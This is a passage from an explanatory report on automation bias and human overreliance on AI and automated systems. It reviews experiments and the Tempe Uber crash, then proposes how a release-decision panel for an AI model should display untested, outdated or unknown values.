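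The two columns compare the radiologists' accuracy with good and bad advice, but neither shows their accuracy without advice. If an inexperienced radiologist would be right 65% of the time alone, the figures in the first row imply that the AI would improve that radiologist's overall accuracy if it were right more than about 75% of the time. The same results can therefore support both a warning about automation bias and a case for buying the software.

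In an experiment by Bond and colleagues (2018), thirty physicians interpreted electrocardiograms, which are recordings of the heart's electrical activity. Wrong automated diagnoses lowered accuracy from 85% to 42% among cardiology fellows and from 86% to 27% among the other physicians. Both groups were also less confident when the automated diagnosis was wrong. They apparently sensed a problem but couldn't correct it, whereas complacent people are usually thought to feel sure that all is well.

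Clinicians have sometimes been unaware of any problem. *Automation complacency* (Saadeh, Janhonen and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2023 randomised crossover study in which the same clinicians worked with and without AI. The AI improved their accuracy and speed overall, but nearly half of the errors they made with it were associated with its misleading advice. The clinicians denied that it had misled them.

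Knowledge of the task seems to reduce automation bias. Kücking and colleagues (2024) tested 210 nurses and physicians who assessed wounds with an AI's advice. Those who had training in wound care, or who were better at the task to begin with, agreed less often with false recommendations. This is compatible with the earlier finding that training does not prevent automation bias, since training can reduce the bias without removing it. Knowing more about AI is less clearly useful. Horowitz and Kahn (2024) found that people with a moderate knowledge of AI were the most likely to rely on it too much, while those with very little tended to avoid it.

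The most common measure in these experiments, how often people agree with a wrong recommendation, can exaggerate the bias. If 50% of doctors give the wrong diagnosis that an AI suggested, but 30% would have given it without the AI, the advice raised the share giving that diagnosis by only 20 percentage points. Researchers can't calculate that increase without an unaided group.

Romeo and Conti's selection may also favour positive results. They searched for papers that mentioned automation bias, over-reliance or cognitive bias, and left out preprints and conference proceedings. Researchers whose experiments on medical AI showed no over-reliance would have had little reason to use those terms.

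### Officials and programmers who disagreed with the machine

Three studies in the review found no automation bias. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023) asked people to make employment decisions about teachers using an algorithm's scores. Participants did not generally follow the scores, but they were more willing to end the contract of a low-scoring teacher with a Moroccan-sounding name than that of a Dutch teacher with a similar score. Selten and colleagues (2023) and Bashkirova and Krpan (2024) also concluded that people mainly accept advice that confirms what they already believe.

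These null results are hardly reassuring, since people who use a score only when it suits their prejudices are not checking it. But this selective use needs a different remedy, because a warning about the algorithm's errors might help people who accept every score but gives people who accept only the scores they like an excuse to ignore the others.

People can also recognise a wrong score in real work. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) studied a hotline for reports of child maltreatment in the United States. A tool gave the call workers a risk score for each report, and a technical fault made some scores wrong. The workers were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval. They could notice when a score did not fit because they had other information about the family, which an operator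 who sees only the score lacks.

Evidence about programmers is thinner. In 2025, METR ran a randomised trial in which 16 experienced developers completed 246 tasks in software projects they knew well, with or without AI tools. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions. They took 19% longer when they could use AI, yet believed afterwards that it had made them about 20% faster. The tools have improved greatly since then, and the trial did not measure how many of the AI's mistakes got through. But it shows that people can judge an AI's individual suggestions critically and still overestimate how much it helps them.

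People also sometimes neglect a useful system. *Humans and Automation* calls this disuse and traces it mainly to false alarms, which designers often underestimate because they overlook how rare the real problem is. Suppose one payment in 1,000 is fraudulent, and an alarm catches every fraud but also sounds for 5% of honest payments. Only about 2% of its alarms will be real. A clerk who starts to ignore them because most are false will also miss the real frauds.

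### When is it reasonable not to check?

Suppose a clerk's check of a payment costs the invoice company $1 and always finds any problem, while a bad payment that gets through costs $500. If one payment in 1,000 is bad, skipping a check costs $500 / 1,000 = $0.50 on average, which is less than the check. If one in 20 is bad, skipping costs $25 on average, so the clerk should check. The two options cost the same when one payment in 500 is bad.

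A clerk who checks nothing at the lower rate is behaving sensibly, but a bad payment will eventually get through. An investigator will then find that nobody had opened an invoice for weeks, which will look like complacency.

Now suppose the program passes 990 of 1,000 payments and cannot read the other ten because the invoices are in French. The rate of bad payments is one in 1,000 among those it passed and one in 20 among those it could not read.

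| What the clerk does | Cost of checks | Expected loss on unchecked payments | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checks nothing | $0 | $745 | $745 |
| Checks all 1,000 | $1,000 | $0 | $1,000 |
| Checks only the ten unread invoices | $10 | $495 | $505 |

Checking the ten unread invoices is the cheapest choice, but the clerk can do this only if the screen shows which ten they are. If all 1,000 payments appear in green, the average expected loss per payment is about $0.75, so the clerk does best to check none, even when they know that ten unread invoices are somewhere in the list.

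With 50 unread invoices, the average expected loss is about $1.73 per payment. A clerk who knew this would check all 1,000 payments for $1,000, although marking the unread ones would have reduced the total cost to $525. A clerk who took green to mean that the program had read every invoice would check none, at an expected cost of $1,725. *Humans and Automation* lists the visibility of an automated system's status indicators among the factors that affect how well people monitor the system.

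Whether checking is worthwhile also depends on who bears the loss. If the clerk does the checking but would lose only $50 of a bonus for each bad payment that goes through, checking is worthwhile to the clerk only when at least one payment in 50 is bad. The company would want the checks even if only one in 500 were bad.

Moray and Inagaki (2000) objected that missing a failure does not prove complacency. An operator has several things to watch and cannot look at them all at once. Someone who glances at a gauge every 20 seconds will miss half of the faults that show for only ten seconds, even if 20 seconds is the best interval given everything else that needs attention. To show complacency, a researcher has to work out the best pattern of monitoring and then show that the operator looked less often than that pattern requires. Moray and Inagaki, as quoted in Aerossurance's *Complacency*, wrote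 that calling behaviour complacent is "to blame the operator for failure to detect signals", when the fault may lie in the system's design.

By this standard, the 1993 experiment shows that automation with constant reliability made people worse at noticing failures, but it does not establish whether they monitored too little. *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* addresses this question with a model that assigns penalties to the ways people divide their attention in a flight simulation. In the model, the best monitoring pattern was the same however reliable the automation was. When the researchers applied the model to earlier data, people with constant, highly reliable automation had monitored in ways that incurred higher penalties. This supports the claim that some participants monitored badly, although different assumed penalties could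 change that conclusion.

Less checking does not always lead to worse decisions. Kupfer and colleagues (2023), also in Romeo and Conti's review, studied dashboards for choosing job applicants. People checked the AI's recommendations less when the dashboard condensed the data heavily, but their decisions were no worse. The researchers had to measure both to find this, because the drop in checking alone would have looked like a harm.

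### Does "complacency" explain anything?

Dekker and Hollnagel (2004) object more broadly, in *Human factors and folk models*, that complacency is a folk model, an everyday idea that sounds like an explanation. They argue that it replaces one label with another instead of breaking the problem into measurable parts, that no evidence could refute it, and that people apply it to situations it was never meant to describe.

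The first two criticisms apply to many accident investigations. An operator misses a warning, and the investigator concludes that the operator was complacent, citing the missed warning as evidence. If the operator had caught it, nobody would have asked about complacency. According to Aerossurance, an aviation safety consultancy, one widely used scheme for classifying human error lists complacency as a mental state without defining it.

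The third charge applies to a review by Britain's Rail Accident Investigation Branch of accidents and near misses among track workers since 2005. "Complacency and over familiarity" was the most common factor, found in 75% of them. In one near miss in 2015, a team had safely walked back from a work site while trains were running, and did the same after lunch. The team agreed that complacency had played a part, but they had no automation to monitor. A more specific explanation is that they had taken a risk once and it had turned out well, which also suggests what to change.

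Experiments are less vulnerable to these criticisms. Parasuraman and colleagues changed how the automation behaved and measured what people detected, so their prediction could have failed, as a similar one did in the air traffic control study. Other researchers have defended the related ideas of trust and mental workload by pointing out that both can be measured separately from performance, through behaviour, bodily signals and people's own reports.

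Dekker and Hollnagel want researchers to focus more on how people perform and less on uncertain states of mind. This loses little in practice. "The operator looked at the panel twice in an hour, and the panel did not show that a sensor had failed" is easier to check than "the operator was complacent", and it identifies two problems that somebody could fix. The experiments are still useful because they show which conditions make people look less often.

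### The Tempe crash

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself, and the person in the driver's seat was there to monitor it and take over if necessary. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) published its report on the crash in 2019.

The car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the software never identified her as a pedestrian. It classified her at different times as a vehicle, a bicycle and "other". Whenever the classification changed, the software stopped using her earlier positions to predict her path, although she was crossing the road steadily. It also treated any object in the "other" category as stationary.

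Uber's software had in effect replaced an unknown value with a safe one. An object of uncertain type might move in any direction, so it would have been safer to assume that it could enter the car's path. The software also did not allow for pedestrians who, like Herzberg, crossed the road outside a crosswalk.

The software had detected an imminent collision by 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had programmed a one-second delay before any emergency response, because false alarms could otherwise make the car brake hard. The car sounded an alert and began to slow down only 0.2 seconds before it hit her, too late for any human monitor to respond.

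The operator would have had to see Herzberg for herself. According to the NTSB, she repeatedly looked at her phone during the trip and looked back at the road about a second before the impact. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. It identified her failure to monitor the road and the car as the probable cause, and described such prolonged distraction as a typical effect of automation complacency.

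The Board also faulted Uber for assessing safety risks inadequately, supervising its operators poorly and having no adequate measures against complacency, and it attributed all three failings to a poor safety culture. The company could review video of its operators but rarely did. A few months before the crash, it had reduced the crew of each test car from two people to one. Further factors, according to the Board, were Arizona's weak oversight of such tests and Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs.

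Moray and Inagaki's objection has less force here than in most accidents. A camera inside the car recorded where the operator was looking, so the Board did not have to infer her inattention from the outcome. Watching the road was also her main task, and the effort it took was tiny compared with the harm of hitting someone. Dekker and Hollnagel's objection is harder to dismiss, because the fact that she was looking at her phone explains why she didn't see Herzberg in time, without any mention of complacency. Complacency is more useful for explaining why a company should expect such inattention when it asks one person to watch a car that usually drives itself correctly. Prosecutors decided not to charge Uber, and in 2023 the operator pleaded guilty to endangerment.

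## Does showing a system's uncertainty reduce overtrust?

Operators rarely have time to check every output, so a display that shows which ones are doubtful could help them decide which to check. Researchers have tried showing uncertainty with percentages, hedging phrases and graded alarms. They have also tried letting people experience failures in training, or making them think before they see the advice. Most of these remedies change how much people rely on a system, but fewer improve their decisions.

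### Following wrong advice and rejecting right advice

A person can err by following advice when it is wrong (overreliance) or rejecting it when it is right (underreliance). Reliance is appropriate to the extent that the person avoids both errors.

Suppose an AI advises a clerk at the invoice company whether to pay or hold each of 100 invoices, and 80 of its recommendations are right. The table compares three hypothetical displays.

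| What the display shows | Advice followed | Wrong advice followed | Right advice rejected | Wrong decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No sign of doubt | 92 | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| "Uncertain", mostly on wrong advice | 80 | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| "Uncertain", on advice picked at random | 80 | 14 | 14 | 28 |

With either marker, the clerk follows 12 fewer recommendations, and a questionnaire might show the same drop in trust for both. But the random marker leads to more wrong decisions than no marker. The two displays would look the same in a study that reports only average trust or average agreement.

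Newer research also shows the gap between stated trust and behaviour. *Trust and Calibration in AI-Mediated Decision Support Under Conditions of Risk* (Fike, Wang and Bashir, 2026) reviews six studies. In one, by Klingbeil and colleagues, people's trust ratings fell after the AI made errors, but their reliance on it fell less. None of the six formally analysed how closely people's reliance matched the system's performance. Six studies are a small sample, but the review suggests that recent research still often measures attitudes where behaviour would be more informative.

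### Confidence scores for pilots and for income predictions

A flight simulator experiment published in 2006 produced one of the better results for confidence displays. Thirty instructor pilots each flew 28 approaches with an aid that helped them detect and handle ice on the aircraft. Half knew only how reliable the aid was overall, while the other half saw its confidence updated continually. The pilots who saw the updates had significantly fewer stalls caused by ice and estimated the aid's accuracy more precisely. They were also more likely to reverse their first response when it wasn't working.

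Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, found that showing an AI's confidence changed people's reliance on it but did not improve accuracy. They asked 72 people to predict whether individuals in 1994 census data earned more than $50,000 a year, based on eight facts such as age and occupation. Participants made their own prediction, then chose whether to keep it or use the AI's. Half of them saw how many times out of ten the AI was right about similar people.

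Participants who saw the AI's confidence scores used its prediction more often when its confidence was above 80%. Those who did not see the scores relied on the AI about equally at every confidence level. Yet the final predictions were no more accurate with the scores than without them. On their own, participants were right 65% of the time and the AI 75%.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that people and the AI found the same cases hard. Participants were less accurate than the AI at every level of its confidence, so they gained nothing by using their own judgement when the AI was unsure. If two clerks are each right 70% of the time, but only the first does well on the cases the AI finds hard, then only the first could improve results by taking over those cases.

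| Cases | AI is right | First clerk is right | Second clerk is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half with high AI confidence | 95% | 70% | 88% |
| Half with low AI confidence | 55% | 70% | 52% |
| All cases | 75% | 70% | 70% |
| All cases, if the clerk follows the AI only when its confidence is high | | 82.5% | 73.5% |

The first clerk can use the confidence score to beat the AI, but the second would do better to follow the AI every time. Zhang and colleagues tried to give some participants an advantage by showing them a person's marital status, which they had withheld from the AI. This made no significant difference to how much confidence scores helped, perhaps because withholding marital status lowered the AI's accuracy only from 84% to 83%.

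A confidence score also needs to be calibrated, meaning that claims made with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. The scores in this experiment were well calibrated. If an AI reports 95% confidence in payments that are right only 70% of the time, showing the score will encourage overtrust. Even calibrated scores can fail to help people decide which answers to check. For example, an AI that is right 75% of the time is perfectly calibrated if it puts "75%" beside every answer. Scores can also become poorly calibrated on new kinds of cases, such as invoices in a language the AI has rarely seen.

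Even a good confidence score helps only if people can act on it. In the earlier example, where a check cost $1 and a bad payment cost $500, checking was worthwhile whenever more than one payment in 500 was bad. A clerk should therefore check any payment with a calibrated confidence below 99.8%, so colouring a cell green at 95% would be a mistake. The pilots could easily check by seeing whether their first response was working, but the people predicting incomes could not look up the answer. This may partly explain why confidence information improved performance only in the pilots' experiment.

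### Hedging by language models

A language model's answers can include expressions of doubt. In *I'm Not Sure, But* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024), 404 people answered eight yes-or-no medical questions using any sources they liked. Most participants also saw answers from an AI search engine, which was wrong on four of the questions. In two groups, half of the AI's answers began with a hedge, either in the first person ("I'm not sure, but it seems like") or impersonal ("It's not clear, but it seems like").

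| Group | Correct answers | Wish to use the AI, from 1 to 5 |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 74.2% | not asked |
| AI without hedges | 63.9% | 3.25 |
| AI with impersonal hedges | 67.9% | 3.36 |
| AI with first-person hedges | 72.8% | 2.91 |

Only the first-person hedges improved accuracy significantly compared with the AI that never hedged. They also made people less keen to use the system. People without the AI did at least as well as any other group, probably because they looked things up. They reported searching the internet for 92.9% of questions, compared with 19.1% for people whose AI never hedged.

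The hedges were placed at random, so they gave no information about which answers were wrong. They probably helped because the AI was wrong half the time, which made any encouragement to check useful. In the group with first-person hedges, a hedge lowered accuracy from 92.2% to 89.2% when the AI was right, and raised it from 43.6% to 52.0% when it was wrong. If the AI is right with probability *r*, such a hedge improves accuracy overall only when

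8.4 × (1 − *r*) > 3.0 × *r*

This is true when *r* is below about 74%, or about 57% for impersonal hedges. These thresholds are rough because they come from an exploratory analysis, but they suggest that random hedging would do harm in a much more accurate system. Such a system would need to hedge mainly on answers that were likely to be wrong.

Hedges can also prompt people to look at the evidence. People reported searching the internet for 34.1% of questions when answers included first-person hedges, up from 23.0% without them. In a preliminary experiment on answers with citations, expressions of doubt led people to check the citations more often. Doubt made people less likely to accept an answer if its citation did not match the answer, but had little effect if it did. This is close to appropriate reliance, and it requires evidence that people can check.

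The exact wording matters too. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) measured how often people relied on an answer after different opening phrases.

| Opening phrase | How often people relied on the answer |
|---|---|
| "I'm not completely sure, maybe it's" | 0% |
| "I'm not 100% sure, maybe it's" | 4% |
| "I'm pretty sure it's" | 52% |
| "I would answer it's" | 68% |
| "I'm pretty certain it's" | 80% |
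| "I am certain it's" | 96% |

People almost never relied on an answer that began with "not 100% sure", even though someone who is 95% sure could truthfully say this. The phrase also included "maybe", which may have had more effect than the rest. "Pretty sure" and "pretty certain" mean much the same, but reliance on them differed by 28 percentage points. All the percentages are multiples of four, which suggests only about 25 responses per phrase, so part of that difference could be chance. If a model switches between such phrases for variety, people could rely on it more or less even though the meaning hasn't changed.

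Newer studies mostly confirm that giving people more information doesn't necessarily help them rely on a system appropriately. In an experiment with 308 people, *Fostering appropriate reliance on large language models* found that explanations made people rely more on both correct and incorrect answers. People relied less on incorrect answers when the model gave sources or when its explanation was inconsistent. This fits the experiment on citations, since sources and inconsistencies can both help readers catch mistakes.

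*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) showed participants an AI's answer, then an explanation. Their accuracy was 49.8% after the answer and 48.8% after the explanation, although their confidence had risen. The researchers had told them the AI was right about 76% of the time. If it was that accurate on these questions, participants would have done much better by accepting every answer, so their main problem was underreliance. The reported statistics imply only about 27 participants, so the exact figures are uncertain.

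### Making people think before they see the advice

Another approach is to change when people see the advice. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) showed 199 people pictures of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI identified that ingredient correctly 75% of the time. Some participants saw its suggestion and an explanation immediately. Others had to make their own choice first, wait 30 seconds, or click a button to see the suggestion. The researchers call these three designs cognitive forcing because they aim to make people think about the problem themselves.

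| Choosing the ingredient to replace | No AI | Advice shown immediately | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct overall | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | no advice | 64% | 48% |

Cognitive forcing reduced overreliance, but people without AI still did best on the questions the AI got wrong. Overall accuracy hardly changed. Judging from the averages, when the AI was right, people were correct about 72% of the time with immediate advice and 67% with cognitive forcing. People therefore seem to have lost most of the gain from following wrong advice less often by rejecting correct advice more often. This tradeoff would still be worthwhile where following wrong advice does much more harm than rejecting correct advice, for example if the first led to a large fraudulent payment and the second only delayed an honest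 one.

Among people who saw the AI's advice immediately, those who also saw its percentage confidence when it was uncertain did not do significantly better than those who saw only the explanation. The experiment had few people in each condition, so a modest benefit could easily have gone undetected.

People rated the cognitive forcing designs as more complex, and gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most. Delay has a more obvious drawback at work, since a 30-second wait on each of 1,000 payments adds up to more than eight hours. A company could require the wait only for large or doubtful payments, but a clerk under time pressure may still look for a way around it.

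The benefit also varied between people. When the AI was wrong, cognitive forcing raised the share of people who got the whole task right from 2% to 11% among those who enjoy demanding mental work, and from 3% to 6% among the others. The second increase could be due to chance. A remedy that works on average may therefore do little for the operators who are least inclined to question advice.

### Experiencing failures in training

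Warning people that a system can fail is less effective than letting them see it fail. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (2008), Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey trained engineering students to run a simulated spacecraft life-support system with an automated aid that raised alarms and diagnosed faults. All the students were told that the aid could fail, but only half saw it miss faults during training, two out of ten.

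In the test that followed, the aid worked correctly nine times and then missed a fault. Among students who had only heard about failures, 80% also missed it, compared with 18% of those who had experienced failures in training. When the aid missed a second fault, the rates were 22% and 18%. The first group had apparently learned about as much from one real failure as the second had from training. Each group had only about ten students, but the difference at the first miss was unlikely to be due to chance. That difference matters in practice because the first missed fault may be the one that causes an accident.

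The training did not help with a different kind of failure, a wrong diagnosis. When the aid gave one at the end of the test, 74% of the students followed it, with almost no difference between the groups. In an earlier experiment by the same laboratory, people who experienced wrong diagnoses in training later checked diagnoses more carefully, but they didn't look for faults more often when the aid was silent. Training on false alarms therefore probably wouldn't prepare operators for blank cells or missed alarms.

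A fifth of the students who followed the wrong diagnosis had looked at all the information they needed to reject it.

### Graded alarms and markers that people ignore

An alarm can also show how likely a problem is. In the earlier fraud example, only about 2% of the alarms were for actual fraud. Suppose a designer divides the same alarms into red and amber, with these results for 100,000 payments.

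| Alarm | Frauds | Honest payments | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single alarm | 100 | 4,995 | 2.0% |
| Red | 80 | 100 | 44% |
| Amber | 20 | 4,895 | 0.4% |

A clerk who checks every red alarm and no amber ones finds 80 frauds with 180 checks. This is much better than having only one kind of alarm and ignoring it because it is nearly always false. But at the same costs as before, the amber alarms are also worth checking, because one in 246 is real and the break-even rate is one in 500. A clerk could easily read amber as "safe to skip". The calculation shows what grading makes possible, but it doesn't predict how operators would respond to it.

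Researchers distinguish compliance, which means acting when an alarm sounds, from reliance, which means taking no precautions when it is silent. False alarms mainly reduce compliance, while missed events mainly reduce reliance, though researchers disagree about how separate the two are. An "uncertain" marker that appears on too many reliable results has the same problem as a false alarm, because operators become less likely to act on it.

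People may ignore a frequent marker because they have learned that it is usually wrong. They may also stop noticing it because they have seen it so often (habituation). Making the marker more accurate helps with learned distrust, and showing it less often or varying its appearance may help with habituation. Some researchers have proposed showing a cue only when someone appears to trust a system too much or too little. This reduces interruptions, but the system must then estimate the person's trust correctly.

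The experiments on hedging and cognitive forcing were too short to show much about habituation. Kim and colleagues asked each person eight questions, and Buçinca and colleagues asked 26. A clerk might see that many markers early in a single shift. Another possible drawback of hedging is that people may switch to a tool that sounds more certain. An early sign of this is that people were less inclined to use an AI that hedged in the first person.

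### Is "unknown" different from "low confidence"?

Suppose an AI reports a 50% chance that an invoice is fraudulent. It may have read the invoice and found evidence on both sides, in which case someone needs to weigh the evidence or find more. Or it may have been unable to open the file and returned 50% by default. That 50% is a placeholder that looks like an estimate, and someone needs to repair the file.

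Researchers sometimes put low confidence and refusal on one scale. *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025) asked a model to write answers at four levels of confidence, with "complete uncertainty, reject to reply" as a fifth level below them. This makes phrases easier to compare, but it treats a refusal as the lowest degree of confidence. A system can also refuse for other reasons, such as a rule against giving medical advice.

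In *Relying on the Unreliable*, people relied on an answer 4% of the time when it followed "I'm not sure, maybe it's" and equally often when it followed "It's impossible to say for sure, maybe it's". People may therefore treat "uncertain" and "unknown" alike when deciding whether to use an answer. This evidence is indirect because both phrases came with an answer, so neither was a true "unknown".

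The wording of a hedge seems to affect what people blame for an AI's uncertainty. When Kim and colleagues asked why the AI had expressed uncertainty, 20.7% of people who saw first-person hedges blamed the AI's own limitations, compared with 7.4% of those who saw impersonal ones. People who saw impersonal hedges more often blamed a hard question or conflicting or unreliable information (51.5% versus 41.3%). An operator who blames the AI might try another tool, while one who blames the evidence might look for more of it.

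None of these experiments directly compared "unknown" with "low confidence" for the same case, although such a test may exist elsewhere. The test would need to record what people did next as well as whether they trusted the answer, because two labels could make people equally cautious but lead them to run different, and possibly useless, checks.

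## How should a panel with unknown values be built and tested?

The aviation and nuclear industries have long had to decide how displays should handle missing, wrong or outdated values. Their guidance is a useful starting point for a panel about AI models, but it does not settle whether to remove a doubtful value, mark it or leave the last good one on the screen.

### Standards for invalid and outdated values

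The main US guidance for airliner cockpits is the Federal Aviation Administration's *Electronic Flight Displays* (2014), advisory circular AC 25-11B. For nuclear control rooms, it is the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC)'s *Human-System Interface Design Review Guidelines* (NUREG-0700). Neither is binding. A manufacturer may show in another way that its cockpit meets the regulations, and an NRC reviewer may accept a control room that departs from a guideline.

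For the instruments that pilots fly by, the FAA says the display should ensure that the crew will not use a value once the system detects that it is lost or wrong, for example by removing the value or putting an "X" through the failed display. The NRC's general guidelines leave more on the screen: a display should show the time where the age of its information matters to the task, and a display that an operator can freeze should have "an obvious reminder that it is in the freeze mode". Under ISA-101, a standard for process plants such as refineries, each company is expected to write its own style guide, so two plants could both follow the standard and treat a failed sensor differently.

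The FAA's failure rankings help explain its preference. Losing the primary attitude displays, which show whether the aircraft is level, is "major" or "hazardous" if the standby display still works. A wrong attitude on both primary displays is "catastrophic", the same rank as losing every attitude display, including the standby. But for vertical speed, losing the displays and misleading both pilots are each ranked "major".

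Removing an old reading from the screen is most attractive when the operator has a backup. The choice also depends on how fast the value can change. If a tank was at 100°F ten minutes ago and can warm or cool by at most 2°F a minute, it is now between 80°F and 120°F, which may be all the operator needs to know. If airspeed can change by 5 knots a second, a one-minute-old reading could be off by 300 knots. An old reading should stay on the screen only with its age beside it, and the software should stop comparing it with a limit as if it were current.

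The FAA also recommends that the processor that produced a wrong value not be the one that flags or removes it. A testing program can't report its own crash, so an AI panel needs a separate program to check when each result last arrived.

In the European Union, Article 14 of the AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limitations and stay aware of automation bias, which the Act mentions by name. An amending law has postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists, such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, National Law Review, 2026). A model that only pays invoices probably falls outside both groups.

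Article 14 does not prescribe how to show a missing value. An accurate panel would probably help overseers more than a notice about automation bias, which a provider might use to try to satisfy the article. Instructions have not prevented the bias in experiments, and an overseer can't understand a limitation if the panel shows the missing value as a green zero.

### A panel for one release decision

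Suppose the invoice company is deciding whether to release a new model, J. J's panel has six fields, and only one contains a complete, current measurement. The company denies internet access to any model that can complete tasks longer than eight hours by itself.

The naive panel below contains the kinds of errors already described, such as a null that became 0 and a budget with no limit to divide by.

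| Field | What the database stores | Naive panel | Proposed panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong payments | 0 in 1,000 trials; limit 1% | "0.0%", green | "0 wrong in 1,000 trials; rate at most 0.3% (95% confidence); limit 1%" |
| Leaks of salary data | No value; reason: not tested | "0.0%", green | "Not tested" |
| Longest task done alone | Lower bound of 16 hours, the top of the test; limit 8 hours | "–", grey | "At least 16 hours (top of test); limit 8 hours" |
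| No payment above $500 | Undecided after 60 minutes; no violation found | "0 violations", green | "Undecided: no proof and no violation after 60 minutes" |
| Daily computing budget | $40 used; limit not chosen | "0% used", green | "$40 used; no limit chosen" |
| Error rate in the pilot | 0.2%, nine days old; due daily; limit 1% | "0.2%", green | "0.2% nine days ago; daily update missing" |
| Overall status | Calculated from the fields above | "Ready", green | "With internet access: not allowed. Without it: on hold, 4 of 6 fields unresolved" |

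A manager looking at the naive panel sees five green cells and a dash. The wrong-payment rate and the leak rate look the same, although one comes from 1,000 trials and the other from none. The proposed panel avoids this because the database keeps the reason for each gap, along with any number, limit and date.

The NRC recommends that each way of coding an alarm represent only one thing. On the proposed panel, colour shows the effect on the decision and shape shows the reason.

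| Field | Colour and shape | Effect on release | What the operator may do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong payments | Green, tick | Meets the limit | Continue |
| Leaks of salary data | Amber, empty outline | Holds it | Run the test, or remove J's access to salary data |
| Longest task done alone | Red, bar ending in an arrow | Rules out internet access | Consider release without internet access |
| No payment above $500 | Amber, question mark | Holds it | Try another verifier, or have the bank enforce a $500 limit |
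| Daily computing budget | Amber, empty slider | Holds it | Choose a limit, or record a decision not to have one |
| Error rate in the pilot | Amber, clock | Holds it | Restore the daily update |

The off-scale field is red because J's lower bound is already above the eight-hour limit. Two of the amber fields can be remedied without further measurement. For example, if the bank refuses every payment above $500, the company no longer needs to prove that J would never attempt one.

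A grey cell for an unknown value could look like something to ignore, because the FAA recommends light grey for the labels of inactive buttons and many office programs use grey in the same way. Users may also read an amber "Not tested" as a moderate risk, because the progression from green through amber to red commonly stands for increasing danger in a cockpit. The words and shapes should reduce that confusion, but only a test with users can show whether they do.

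### When should the summary light be green?

The light shows whether every required field meets its limit. The answer is no if any field is known to fail, regardless of the others. It is unknown if no field is known to fail but at least one is unknown, and yes only if all of them pass. For J with internet access, the answer is no because the task length fails its limit. Without internet access, that limit no longer applies and four fields are unknown, so the answer is unknown.

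The NRC has a similar rule for test equipment that combines several checks. A "test passed" light comes on only if every relevant signal is within tolerance, and when the equipment fails, the display should identify the signals responsible. NRC guidelines also advise against combining alarms that call for different actions if the operator can't readily tell which one has gone off. J's four open fields need four different actions, so their names should appear beside the light. If a fifth field goes bad while the status is already "on hold", the light should signal again, because its colour stays the same and the operator may otherwise miss the change.

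The best objection to a strict light is that it will rarely be green on a large panel. If each field is available 95% of the time and the gaps are independent, all fields are available 74% of the time on a panel with six fields, but only 21% of the time on a panel with 30. An operator who sees amber four times out of five will soon stop checking the cause.

It is better to decide in advance which fields a release needs, and calculate the light from only those, than to let it turn green when most fields are available. The second approach would hide the gaps the light is meant to reveal. A manager in a hurry could still make an untested field optional, so changing the list of required fields should need the same approval as changing a limit.

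A company could also leave out the summary light. Users would then have to read the fields, which might be good for a single important release. But if they had 50 models to compare, they would probably count green cells, and so summarize the panel without an agreed rule.

### Words, symbols and worst cases

Symbols are quick to recognise, take little space and don't need translating. A large X over a failed cockpit display works well because the pilot has to know at once not to use it, and the reason for the failure can wait. A release decision is slower, and the reason a value is unknown determines what to do next. For test equipment, the NRC recommends messages without abbreviations or numeric codes, because people make mistakes when they have to look codes up.

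The FAA recommends that a change of text should not be the only thing that draws attention to a new state, and that colour should usually have a second cue such as shape. A short phrase with a shape satisfies both. If space is tight, the company should remove decoration before it removes the phrase, and it should never hide a field because it is empty.

Designers must also choose whether to show an untested risk as "unknown" or as the worst possible value. The argument for the worst value is that a program can use it without a special rule, and a user in a hurry will err on the safe side, whereas "unknown" lets users assume whatever suits them. The worst value also keeps totals valid, as in a budget that counts each unreported job at its maximum cost.

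But showing a leak risk of "100%" for J would rank an untested model below one that had leaked data in 40% of trials, and the engineers might try to repair J instead of testing it. Users who learned that most values of 100% were only assumptions might also ignore a measured 100%. The company can avoid these problems by using the worst case in its calculations but showing "Not tested" on the screen. If the worst case comes from a real limit, such as a $10 cap on each job, the figure is informative and should also appear on the screen.

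### Blocking a release or recording an override

The simplest policy is to block a release until all required fields are resolved, with no overrides. People under pressure can find a reason to override almost anything, and if most requests succeed, overriding the hold becomes routine. The strongest argument for allowing overrides is that nobody can write rules that cover every situation. Suppose release J contains a security fix for the model now in use, and the only open field is a pilot reading that is nine days old. Blocking J would keep the company exposed to a known danger because one reading is out of date.

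A reasonable compromise is to allow overrides only for some reasons. A second manager could approve an outdated reading for 24 hours, because the company has some evidence and can withdraw J if the next reading is bad. An untested leak risk should not be overridden while J can read salary data, because nobody can take back leaked information. The unset budget needs no override, because setting a limit takes no longer than explaining why there isn't one.

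The panel should show who approved an override, why, and when it ends. On Air Canada Flight 143, the captain believed that the maintenance department had authorised a take-off with blank fuel gauges. If only recorded authorisations had counted, he could have checked the record and discovered that there was none. Overrides should also expire automatically. The NRC recommends this for bypasses, which switch off part of a system for testing. The system should remove them when the test is over, and operators should know about all of them.

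### Evidence behind the design rules

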